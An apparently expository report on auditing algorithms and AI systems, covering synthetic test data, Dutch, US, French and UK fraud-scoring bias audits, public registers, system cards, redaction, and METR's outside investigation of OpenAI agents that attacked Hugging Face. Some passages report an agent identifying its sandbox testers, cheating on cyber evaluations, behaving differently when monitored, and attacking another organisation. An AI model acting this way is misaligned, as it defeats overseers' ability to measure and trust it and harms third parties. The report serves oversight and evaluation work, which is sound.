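- The agent simulations agree with real events in kind, since OpenAI's agents did attack Hugging Face in July 2026. That doesn't show that agents attack as often in real work as they do in a simulation.

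An auditor with a few days in a secure room can check a generator by comparing each group's flag rates on real and synthetic claims. If the gap between two groups is 7.5 percentage points in the real claims and zero in the synthetic ones, the generator has failed to reproduce a relationship in the real data that contributes to the gap. Agreement on large groups is weaker evidence about small groups, for which auditors most need synthetic claims.

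Models that can recognise a test pose a different problem. Unlike a set of decision trees, a language model may detect that a claim is synthetic because every name is common and every company is fictional. In April 2026, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred its human operator's identity and reconstructed some of the institute's recent research activity. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

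A model that recognises a test can bias the result in either direction. It may behave well because it detects signs of monitoring, or attack targets freely because it infers that they are fake. Testers can check for this by training a simple classifier to tell test cases from real ones. If the classifier is right nine times out of ten, the model under test can probably tell them apart too. Testers can then remove the distinguishing clues and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

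### Stand-ins for a classified system

ARIA's TV Spoilers scenario tests whether an application can discuss a series without giving away the plot. This is much like testing whether an application can discuss a region without revealing what an agency knows about it, but the scenario uses no real secrets.

Testing the message model requires a stand-in for its ranking task. An outside examiner could collect 3 million public messages, such as forum posts and published emails, and add 200 invented ones about smuggling a banned pesticide. The model would rank them all, and the examiner would count how many of the 200 reached the top 5,000, the number analysts have time to read. The stand-in must be hard in the same ways as the real task, with rare useful messages, transcription errors, slang, and languages with little training text. The examiner can choose such languages from public sources without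 knowing which ones the agency handles.

There are three ways to run this test, and they need different permissions. The examiner could test the supplier's original model in the open, which requires only the supplier's consent but misses everything that the agency's further training changed. The examiner could also train a copy of that model on invented analysts' choices, which tests the agency's method but not its result. The best option is to carry the public messages into the secure building and run the deployed model on them, which protects the agency's messages and leaves only the score for an official to clear. (Classified benchmarks go a step further by using secret questions as well.)

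If the model ranks 180 of the 200 planted messages in the top 5,000, the examiner can report a rate of 90%, with a margin of about 4 points. That margin covers only sampling error. The agency's real targets may write differently from smugglers on a public forum, perhaps using code words that no outsider could invent, and planting 20,000 messages would not remove that uncertainty. The test also can't show whether the analysts' past choices taught the model to overlook a particular country. A cleared reviewer could run the model on real messages that analysts had found important by other means, and publish only whether the result was close to the one from the planted messages.

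## Audits of welfare, tax and student-grant systems

Outsiders have also examined systems that governments used on real people's records. In six well-documented cases, they obtained the records, the model or at least the agency's own test results. All six systems select people for fraud checks or tax audits, and in each case there was evidence that some groups were checked more than others. How much the outsiders could measure depended mostly on how they gained access.

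### Rotterdam: a records request and an accident

Journalists at Lighthouse Reports sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries. Rotterdam was the only one of the dozens of cities they contacted that handed over its model. The negotiations took nearly two years, according to the Lighthouse Reports methodology. The city first released the model's training code, the list of inputs and its own evaluations, and eventually the trained model file.

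Rotterdam refused to release the training data on privacy grounds and instead sent a web page with a chart for each input. The page's code contained the real rows behind the charts. The city later said this should not have happened and reported it to its privacy officer. The rows had no names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city asked Lighthouse to delete them, but Lighthouse moved them to a secure location and decided to keep them until publication.

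With the rows and the model, the journalists could run a much larger version of the matched-pair test. They copied the dataset twice, made everyone a man in one copy and a woman in the other, and scored both. They did the same for the other inputs, and counted anyone above the cutoff for the top tenth of scores as flagged.

- When everyone had poor Dutch, the model flagged 2.2 times as many people as when everyone had good Dutch.
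- In the unaltered data, the share of parents above the threshold was 1.7 times their share of the dataset. When the journalists changed only parenthood, the factor for a parent of one child fell to 1.09, so most of the gap came from other inputs that go with being a parent.
- The model was more than five times as likely to flag an invented migrant mother as a single Dutch man with the opposite characteristics.

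The training data also revealed a fault that nobody could have found in the model's decision trees. Age was by far the most influential input, but the data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. The model's harsh treatment of young people was therefore based on very few cases.

Rotterdam did not release the labels that recorded which of these people had broken the rules, so the journalists could not compare error rates. The model's code included a script for checking whether women, young people or certain districts were over-represented among the high scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script. Rotterdam had suspended the model in mid-2021, more than a year before agreeing to hand it over. The city declined to share details of the replacement it was building.

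### Amsterdam: the city runs the tests

When Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for its documents and code in January 2023, the city provided them immediately. It was developing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation, and had worked hard to make it fair. The model used 15 inputs, none of which stated gender, nationality or ethnic background.

Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed the tests, city staff ran them on the real applications, and the journalists received only totals. For each group, the journalists asked for the number of people rightly flagged, wrongly flagged, rightly passed and wrongly passed. From these counts they could calculate every common measure of fairness, including ones the city had not chosen.

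| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows show that the model is harsher on non-Dutch applicants, while the last shows that its flags are less reliable for Dutch applicants. The results differ because the city's reviewers judged about 60% of non-Dutch applicants worth investigating, compared with about 47% of Dutch applicants (calculated from the table). The city admitted that the reviewers' label was open to subjective interpretation. Amsterdam had decided to equalise the measure in the second row, on the grounds that a needless investigation harms the person investigated.

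To reduce the model's bias, the city retrained it, giving more weight to Western applicants who had merited investigation and to non-Western ones who had not. The gap by nationality almost disappeared. The city then ran the model on all incoming applications for three months in 2023. (Lighthouse dates the pilot June to August, and the City of Amsterdam's register entry April to July.) The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations but did not find problems much more reliably than caseworkers had. The city shelved it in November 2023.

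This kind of access requires trusting the city, which could have sent invented numbers. Lighthouse saw no sign of that, and the results largely agreed with internal reports. But the city could not reproduce its own split between training and test data, and some figures for the retrained model differed from the city's published bias report by more than rounding would explain. An enclave could have certified which code ran, but not that the city had loaded the right records.

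### The Dutch student grant: linking records at the statistics office

DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used to pay more to students who lived away from their parents, and checked whether they did. From 2012 to 2023 it gave each of these students a risk score from 0 to 180 based on type of education, age and distance from the parental home. Staff went down the list by region and chose whom to check, and contractors visited the homes.

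The first evidence of bias came from lawyers who had defended students. Journalists approached 70 of them, and 32 shared information on 376 court cases. In 367 of these cases the student had a migrant background, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023). The figure covers only students who went to court with one of those 32 lawyers.

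DUO could not check this from its own files because it does not hold the information. The education minister later told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the grant system does not record the specific nationality of non-Dutch students because the law on grants doesn't require it. In *Onderzoek Misbruik Uitwonendenbeurs*, a study for the ministry, the consulting firm PwC relied on migration statistics by postcode and concluded that it could not say with certainty whether DUO had treated like cases alike.

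Statistics Netherlands (CBS), the national statistics office, does hold data on where people and their parents were born. *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), by Algorithm Audit, a non-profit foundation that tests algorithms for bias, describes how the foundation, DUO and CBS combined this data with DUO's.

1. Algorithm Audit chose eight populations to study. The main two were everyone who held the grant on 1 February 2014 (about 248,650 students) and on 1 February 2019 (about 50,230). The others were two random samples and the students who had lodged objections in four different years.
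2. DUO sent the records to CBS, with what had happened to each student: risk category, whether staff selected them for a check, what the visit found, and how any objection ended.
3. CBS added each student's origin. Students born abroad take their own country of birth. Those born in the Netherlands take their mother's country of birth, or their father's if she was born in the Netherlands or her birthplace is unknown. Grandparents don't count, so the third generation counts as Dutch.
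4. CBS counted students by origin in 1,401 groups, such as 19- and 20-year-olds on the lowest vocational courses who lived one to two kilometres from their parents. It rounded the counts to the nearest ten and gave figures only for groups of more than ten people.
5. On 6 May 2024 CBS gave the tables to DUO and Algorithm Audit. It published them two weeks later.
6. Algorithm Audit compared the groups at each stage of the process and published its code.

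Neither DUO nor Algorithm Audit needed to know the origin of any individual student. The results below show the share of students with a non-European migration background at each stage. (The 2019 starting share follows from the published counts.)

| Stage | Students, 2014 | Non-European background | Students, 2019 | Non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% | 50,230 | about 39% |
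| High risk, according to the score | 42,800 | 36.0% | 14,850 | 37.7% |
| Visited after selection by staff | 2,810 | 63.2% | 740 | 69.1% |
| Visit found no misuse | 1,570 | 45.5% | 410 | 59.1% |
| Visit found misuse | 1,240 | 86.3% | 330 | 75.8% |

In 2014, students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely as Dutch-origin students to get a high risk score, 6.2 times as likely to be checked, and 3.0 times as likely to have a visit that found nothing. Staff selected about 3.2% of students with a non-European background for checks, compared with about 0.5% of Dutch-origin students.

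The score did not use origin, but two of its three inputs were correlated with it. The score treated vocational students as riskier, and in 2014, 63% of students on the lowest vocational courses had a non-European background, compared with 13% at universities. Living near one's parents had a similar effect. Age had the opposite effect, because the score treated young students as riskier and students with a non-European background tended to be older.

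The 2019 results best show why audits should follow people through the whole process. That year the scores showed almost no overall gap, with a ratio of 0.9, partly because students whose parents' address was missing were given the risk category "unknown". This group included many refugees and other migrants. Yet staff selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often. An auditor who had only the scores might well have passed the system.

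Algorithm Audit did not investigate the cause, but it found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced and suggested that work instructions, such as one excluding student houses from visits, could explain part of the effect. However, DUO had known since 2010 that staff mainly picked vocational students "with a non-Dutch-sounding last name", according to a report quoted in Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*.

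By DUO's own judgement, about 60% of the visited students with a non-European background were misusing the grant in 2014, against about 17% of the other students it visited. Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of proven cases in this group mostly to excessive checking. That explains the rise in the group's share from 22% to 63% in the table, but not the further rise to 86%. Either misuse was more common in this group or the visits were more likely to find it. The second explanation is quite plausible, because DUO had noticed "a certain bias" in its contractors' reports years earlier and lost one in four of the court cases in the lawyers' survey. The random samples were too small to settle the question.

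The outsiders also depended on DUO to send complete records, and Algorithm Audit says it cannot guarantee that the data or the queries were free of errors. It does not describe how CBS matched the people in the two sets of records. The counts per risk category add up to 3,180 students selected in 2014, not 2,810, perhaps because some visits never took place. The auditor had to specify its 1,401 groups in advance, so it could not look at individual cases to follow up on an unexpected result.

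Some auditors will not have a statistics office willing to help. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) tested a method that needs no data on students' origin. Software sorts students into clusters and looks for the clusters that the score treats worst. The worst-treated cluster had more vocational students and more students living near their parents, which matches the CBS tables. A person still has to guess which protected group a cluster might represent, though in this case the researchers could check the guess.

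DUO told NL Times that the CBS figures showed an even stronger distortion than PwC's research had suggested, but stressed that it was unintended. The government had already apologised in March 2024. In October a Dutch court ruled that evidence from the discriminatory checks was invalid, and in November the minister announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students, according to the timeline in Algorithm Audit's *DUO CUB*. The revision of past decisions was still under way in June 2026, when Ministerie van OCW's *Stand van de Uitvoering OCW 2026* (2026) updated the Dutch Senate on it.

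### US tax audits: researchers inside the Treasury

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't record taxpayers' race either. Tax returns and much of the method for choosing whom to audit are confidential. On his first day in office, President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess how their programmes affect racial equity. Treasury economists then worked with a Stanford team, and this let the team analyse more than 148 million anonymised returns and about 780,000 audits for the 2014 tax year, according to Stanford HAI (2023).

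The researchers did not have race data for every taxpayer, so they calculated upper and lower limits on the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers. They estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from name and neighbourhood, then measured the gap in two ways. The first method counts a person with a probability of 0.8 as 80% Black and 20% not, which blurs the two groups and tends to understate the gap. The second fits a line to audit rates as the probability rises from 0 to 1 and compares its two ends. This tends to overstate the gap, since audit rates may also rise with other factors associated with living in a mostly Black neighbourhood. If both tendencies hold, the true gap lies between the two results. The researchers checked this on taxpayers in North Carolina, where voter records include race.

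Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Even the lower figure is far from equal treatment. The estimate depends on the assumption about the two tendencies, which the CBS tables did not need.

Access to the returns also let the team look for causes. Much of the disparity arose among people who claimed the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-paid workers. Black taxpayers made 21% of these claims but faced 43% of the audits of claimants, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places*. Elzayn and colleagues attribute the gap among claimants largely to a policy decision to look for overclaimed credits rather than other kinds of underpayment. When they simulated auditing the same number of claimants, selected by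 total unpaid tax, the Black share of those audited fell and the IRS found more unpaid tax. Each audit cost more, however, because it involved checking business income instead of whether a child qualified.

In 2023 the IRS commissioner told the Senate that the agency's initial findings supported the study, and the IRS later said it would substantially cut audits of the credit. Outsiders can't rerun the analysis because nobody can publish the tax returns.

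### France and the UK: code in one, results in the other

France's family benefits fund, the Cnaf, has used a score to choose which households to check. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code of an older version and published an analysis in November 2023. According to a deputy's question in the Assemblée nationale, the model gave each characteristic a coefficient between −0.81 and +0.89, added them up and converted the sum into a risk score from 0 to 1. Anyone with the code can therefore calculate the score for any family whose characteristics they specify.

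The fund kept the code of the version in use secret. In October 2024, 15 organisations challenged the algorithm before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. In a brief by La Quadrature du Net, they argue, among other things, that targeting single-parent families discriminates by sex. The fund published the code of its latest model on 15 January 2026. Five days later, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026), it filed a brief that still defended keeping the current code secret and did not mention the publication.

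Like the benefit model's trees, the code can't show how large the gaps between real groups are. The Cnaf had told Lighthouse that it had never audited its model for bias. The campaigners then obtained an internal study from 2025. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), the study recognised that the algorithm had discriminatory effects. In January 2026 ten more organisations joined the case, and the coalition was asking the court to refer it to the EU's Court of Justice.

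The fund now has an ethics committee that includes members from claimants' associations, and it publishes minutes of the committee's meetings. Its working group discussed why some households are over-represented among the high scores, according to minutes from Cnaf (2025). The fund still relies on the model, which it credits with 26% of the frauds it detects (Cnaf, 2026).

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions did the reverse, releasing some results but little about how the model works. Ministers at first refused to publish results from trials of the model that scores requests for advance payments, saying fraudsters could use them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, then obtained an 11-page fairness analysis under freedom-of-information law. It showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and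 nationality, but the department concluded that there were "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment", according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

Statistical significance is nearly useless for describing the gaps between groups here, because the model scores close to a million requests a year. With two groups of 100,000 people and a flag rate of 10%, a difference in flag rates of either 0.3 or 15 percentage points would count as significant. Readers need the size of each gap, and publishing it would be of little use to fraudsters.

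After criticism from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) committed to publishing its analysis of bias, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*. The department later published an assessment of its own model, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, on the government's website. It covers a year in which the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* says that the department went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret. Civil Service World reports that the operational details the department did release are heavily redacted where they cover how it collects, processes and shares data.

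### Auditors with a right of entry

None of these outsiders had a general right to demand what they saw. Public auditors do, within the limits of their legal powers, and in Rotterdam they examined the model before Lighthouse did. The Rotterdam Court of Audit, the city's auditor, had warned that using fluency in Dutch as an input could lead to unwanted discrimination. According to an article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site, the city paused the model in 2021 after external government-backed auditors found that people could not tell whether it had flagged them, and that some of its data risked biased results. (Rotterdam told Lighthouse that its own tests had also found bias that it could not remove.) Lighthouse's work two years later measured the bias much more precisely, but the auditors had more effect on claimants because the model was still running when they examined it.

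The Dutch data protection authority also used its own powers to investigate DUO. By the end of 2024, it had found that DUO gave some students higher risk scores without proper justification and never evaluated whether the algorithm worked. PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) summarises these findings.

At national level, the Netherlands Court of Audit can choose which systems to examine. In 2022 it applied its audit framework to nine central government algorithms, including one the police use to predict where crime will occur. Six of the nine did not meet its basic requirements. The court uses the framework mainly to check whether an agency has its algorithm under control, for example whether someone is responsible for it and whether anyone checks it for bias. This doesn't produce a number like DUO's 6.2, but it lets the court compare a police system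 with a benefits system. The audit also included algorithms that no journalist had asked about.

### Which systems outsiders get to see

The table compares how the six main cases came to light.

| System | What opened it | How outsiders learned about groups | What they never saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | Records requests, then the city's mistake | Inputs such as language and gender | Who had really broken the rules |
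| Amsterdam | A records request to a willing city | The city's own records, as totals | Individual applications |
| DUO | Press reports, then an agency willing to share data | Birthplaces held by CBS | Individual students; how staff chose them |
| US tax audits | A presidential order | Estimates from names and neighbourhoods | Each taxpayer's actual race |
| French benefits | Requests, a lawsuit and an internal study | Inputs in the code, then the internal study | The fund's individual records |
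| UK advances | Records requests and a parliamentary committee | The department's own analysis | The model and the records |

Outsiders gained access to more of these systems through accidents or pressure than through audit law. Rotterdam's data came out by accident, and DUO invited outside researchers only after the press reported on it. The French fund published its current code during a lawsuit.

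Outsiders also tend to get access to a system late. Rotterdam had stopped using its model, DUO had abandoned its score, and the American study used returns that were nearly a decade old when its first results appeared. Agencies probably find it easier to give access to a system they no longer need to defend. Such late audits mostly help people who have already been through the checks, and only if compensation follows, as it did for DUO's students.

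These six cases are a poor guide to how common bias is. Scandals draw attention to the worst systems, and journalists are less likely to publish an investigation that found nothing. Selection can also make bias look rarer than it is, as it does with sandboxes. If journalists ask 40 cities for their models and the only city that agrees has a biased one, the share of biased models among the 40 could be anything from 2.5% to 100%.

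Amsterdam's case is more informative than that calculation suggests. The city opened its model because it had tried hard to make it fair, so the model should have done better than average. It still failed in live use, which is some reason to doubt that less careful cities have done better. These six cases don't support a similar conclusion about systems that decide visas or guide the police, because all six systems choose people for financial checks.

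## Public registers, system cards and redacted reports

Lighthouse Reports sent more than 100 records requests before one city handed over its model. A public register of algorithms should spare outsiders some of that work, since people can only ask to see a system if they know it exists. Register entries are short and prove little, so some agencies and companies also publish a longer document about a system, with the sensitive parts removed. They write these documents themselves, and readers have to work out what is missing.

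### What the registers miss

| Register | Size | A check on how complete it is |
|---|---|---|
| US federal AI inventory | More than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies (2025) | In 2023, GAO found full information on every listed use at only 5 of 20 agencies |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | 33 records (January 2025) | In a 2023 National Audit Office survey, about 32 of 87 public bodies already used AI |
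| Dutch algorithm register | More than 1,000 algorithms (end of 2025) | In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government and found 5% of them in the register |

The UK register has grown since January 2025, and the three totals cover different kinds of systems. American agencies list office tools such as chat assistants alongside systems that affect people's rights. The Dutch register also includes simple rule-based algorithms. British departments must record only tools that strongly influence decisions about the public or interact with it directly. The Dutch 5% looks worse than it is, because many of the 433 systems were experiments and no law required ministries to register them.

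Entries in the American register give a system's purpose, its stage of development and whether the agency considers it high-impact. British and Dutch entries usually also describe the data and the role of staff in the decision. Few entries in any of the three registers give error rates for different groups, so an auditor can use a register to identify which systems to ask about but can rarely judge from it whether a system is fair.

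Agencies that compile their own lists also decide what to include. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) notes that existing California law requires an inventory of all high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use. In the first round in 2025, the agencies reported no such systems, although the state's employment department had used software to score unemployment claims for fraud.

Anyone with a second list can estimate how much a register misses. Suppose a national register contains 60 systems, and an auditor finds 40 systems in published contract notices, 15 of which are also in the register. The register caught 15 of the auditor's 40, or 37.5%. If it caught the same share of all systems, the total is

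$$\hat{N} = \frac{60 \times 40}{15} = 160$$

Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Because the second list has only 40 systems, the 95% interval for the total is wide, from about 115 to 265. The estimate also assumes that a system's chance of being in the register doesn't depend on whether it appears in a contract notice. In practice, a large, well-known system probably appears in both and a small spreadsheet tool in neither, so 160 is more likely to be too low than too high.

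### The closed part of the EU database

The AI Act will create an EU-wide database of high-risk AI systems. Companies that sell these systems must register them, and so must public authorities that use them. An authority that finds a system missing from the database may not use it.

Article 49(4) sends systems for biometrics, law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control to a secure section that the public cannot read. Only the European Commission and the national supervisors of those systems have access. The entries are also shorter:

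| Information | Public section | Closed section |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, name of the system, purpose, status | Yes | Yes |
| Basic description of the data and how the system works | Yes | No |
| Certificate and declaration of conformity | Yes | No |
| Instructions for use | Yes | No |
| Public authority's summaries of its impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Provider's reasons for considering a listed system not high-risk | Yes | No |

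The supervisor of a border force's risk-scoring tool can learn from the database that the tool exists and what it is for, but has to ask the border force what data the tool uses. An equality body cannot see the closed section, so it has to hear about a system from someone else before it can use its right to request documents.

Some secrecy is reasonable here, because smugglers could exploit knowledge of which travel patterns raise a score. But there seems to be little reason to leave a short description of the data out of a database that only supervisors with the right clearance can read. British police face-recognition tests show how much can be public. The Home Office has released the National Physical Laboratory's error rates by threshold and ethnic group, which go well beyond anything in the closed section. Article 49 also does not require the Commission to publish even the number of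 closed entries per country. Publishing that number would endanger nobody, and researchers could compare it with contract notices.

The register will matter little before December 2027, when the high-risk duties are due to begin. The benefit model would then be in the public section, because Article 49(4) does not cover benefits.

### A card for the benefit model

A system card describes a system's purpose, data, tests, limits and safeguards. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), advises evaluators to publish as much as they safely can: the purpose of a test, the method, the exact version tested, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest.

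California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires the largest companies that build the most advanced AI models to summarise how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, according to Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The law allows a company to put the required information in a system card.

Here is a full card for the benefit model, with invented details:

1. **Purpose.** The model scores 20,000 welfare claims a year, so that investigators can choose 1,000 to visit.
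2. **Contact.** J. Visser, junior analyst, with a direct telephone number.
3. **Builder.** A named consulting firm, for €480,000 over four years, at €950 a day.
4. **Version.** 3.2, in use since 4 June, with its hash.
5. **Inputs.** 60, each with its name.
6. **Model.** 300 decision trees, printed in full.
7. **Training data.** 5,200 past investigations, 71% of them in the harbour district, where 30% of claimants live.
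8. **Results.** Investigators visited 1,000 flagged claimants last year and found fraud in 240 cases.
9. **Language.** The model flagged 11% of foreign-language claimants and 9% of native speakers in a sample of 1,000 each, a gap of 2 points with a margin of 2.6.
10. **Small groups.** The model flagged 4 of 40 Dari speakers.
11. **Outside tests.** An auditor ran 3,000 pairs of claims, attached in full, that differed only in language. Changing the language added a flag in 40 pairs and removed one in 10.
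12. **Known fault.** Claims with a blank rent field score too low.
13. **Complaints.** A widow with five children in Canal Street had three visits in one year, and the city apologised to her.
14. **Safeguards.** A second officer must approve any cut in benefit, and claimants have six weeks to appeal.

### Redacting the card line by line

Eight of the 14 lines need redactions. The city should replace each redacted passage with text that still informs the reader, and a named body should hold the original.

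| Line | Public version | Reason for the cut | Who holds the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Contact | The head of the benefits department, through a staffed mailbox | Personal data of a junior employee | The city's data protection officer |
| 3. Builder | The firm's name and the total price | The day rate is a trade secret | The city's auditor |
| 5. Inputs | 49 names, including age, language and district, plus "11 inputs on income and housing that a claimant could misstate" | Fraudsters could fake the 11 | The data protection authority |
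| 6. Model | "300 decision trees", with the average effect of age, sex, language and district on the score | Trade secret, and the trees would reveal the 11 inputs | The national statistics office |
| 10. Small groups | "31 of 290 speakers of six less common languages" | A count of 4 could identify people | The national statistics office |
| 11. Outside tests | The results, how the auditor wrote the claims, and five specimen pairs | The firm could tune the model to the pairs | The auditor |
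| 12. Known fault | "Some incomplete claims score too low. The city will publish the details by 1 March" | Fraudsters could leave the field blank | The national audit office |
| 13. Complaints | "One claimant had three visits in a year, and the city apologised" | Neighbours could recognise her | The city's ombudsman |

The city would probably most like to cut line 7, because it shows that the model learned to detect fraud mainly from one district. But the line contains no personal data, no trade secret and nothing a fraudster could use. Embarrassment is not a valid reason to cut it, and it is the most important fact on the card.

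A poorly chosen substitute can hide as much as a deletion. The city could replace line 9 with "between 5% and 15% of each language group", which would be true, but it would also be true if the model flagged 6% of native speakers and 14% of everyone else. A range can replace an absolute figure, such as a price, but it should not hide the comparison readers are looking for. If the city has to withhold the two rates, it should publish the gap between them.

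Whoever makes the redactions must also check them against each other and against everything else the city has published. The total in line 10 protects the Dari speakers only if the city doesn't publish separate counts for the other five languages, since a reader could subtract those from the total to get the Dari count. If an old council paper lists all 60 inputs, removing 11 of them from the card protects nobody and makes the city look evasive.

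The five specimen pairs in line 11 follow ISED's advice to give outsiders metadata, and possibly synthetic examples, instead of a sensitive dataset. ISED also warns that a developer can use the published part of a test set to generate similar training data, so withholding a small part does little good. Five of the 3,000 pairs are few enough to publish safely, but enough for a reader to see that the auditor didn't write absurd claims.

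The redaction in line 12 has an end date. Most redactions stay in place because nobody remembers to lift them, and a fault is no longer worth hiding once the firm has repaired it. The firm itself needs the full description of the fault immediately. ISED distinguishes the public from trusted bodies, such as governments or oversight agencies, and from the system's owner, who may need all the details to fix it.

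A sceptical reader will still question line 5. The city states that the 11 unnamed inputs concern income and housing, but one of them might be "lives in a refugee hostel", a housing input that is also a close proxy for nationality. The data protection authority holds the list so that it can check for such inputs, since readers cannot.

### Statements, full copies and laws

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, prints a redaction statement at the top of its reports. The statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers material from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In it, METR says the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

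A list of what was cut from a report is more useful than a general assurance. When a reader asked about the cuts in METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Sato listed what had been removed: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He added that none of the cuts affected the conclusions. The table of cuts serves the same purpose for the benefit model.

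The statement is useful only if the reviewer read the full text. METR (2025) received drafts with and without redactions for its review of a pilot risk report by Anthropic. It also had the unredacted version for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which has a section on what Anthropic removed from the public version.

A later case shows that full access can uncover errors in a published report. Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and reported that none of them believed it met the threshold. Five had at first given a different answer, and Anthropic had followed up with them. While preparing METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question.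 They called the published sentence inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it. No member of the public could have found the error, because it was in a summary and not in a redacted passage.

METR also judged that Anthropic's evidence did not support its conclusion of very low risk, though METR reached the same conclusion from other evidence. Anthropic let METR publish that criticism and redacted nothing. But Anthropic had the right to veto the review, because the two were still trying out the arrangement. METR wants future agreements to let the company redact reviews but not veto them. As long as a veto exists, readers see only the reviews that the company allowed, and they can't tell whether it blocked others that may have been harsher.

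Under SB 53, a company may redact its published documents only where necessary to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years, according to Public.law. The duty to describe each redaction is the most useful part, because a specific bad reason is harder to defend than a general one.

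The law is weaker on checking, because it doesn't require anyone outside the company to read the originals. The bill's history on CalMatters shows that an earlier version would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, with a summary for the state's attorney general, but legislators removed that requirement. The attorney general can seek penalties for breaches and could presumably demand the originals in a lawsuit.

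Martinez (2025) points out that SB 53 allows redaction only in published documents. The largest developers therefore seem to have to send California's Office of Emergency Services unredacted summaries of their internal risk assessments, though the public cannot get these through a records request. SB 53 applies to AI companies and not government agencies, but a city could easily copy its wording into its own rules. The city could also require, as SB 53 does not, that an outside party hold the redacted text and that each redaction expire on a set date.

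An outside holder has to be able to keep the full text secret. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Dividing the full versions of the eight lines among seven holders limits what any one leak would reveal, but it also gives attackers more targets.

### Six days at OpenAI

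The best-documented terms for an outside review of this kind come from OpenAI. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits, to investigate. Their terms appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The researchers agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July. Six resembled questions METR had published the day before in a proposal for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to the problem. OpenAI also set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. They did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked,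 or whether its planned remedies would help.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises METR's proposal, so readers can compare what METR wanted with what it got.

| What METR proposed | What the researchers had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | No queries to the main model; use of GPT-5.6 Sol, the other one |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments to reconstruct incidents | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
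| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; the causes in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, in three visits |

OpenAI told the outside researchers that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. That may be a sensible precaution, but it prevented the outside researchers from testing whether the model would do the same thing again.

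The original plan was for two days. During the first two visits the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They noted in their draft reports that the set had gaps, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied another 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from a much simpler search. METR then drew 100 log entries at random from a separate source and looked for each one in the transcripts, much as an auditor might check a register against contract notices. It estimated that it had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, told reporters that the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, so a report after the planned two days would probably have been wrong in places.

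The researchers could describe the scope and terms of their work freely, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Footnotes in the published report mark where OpenAI removed some figures to protect its intellectual property. OpenAI also limited the published report to 30 verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The researchers paraphrased some of the others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets to distinguish them from quotations. They state that, apart from the cuts they note, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

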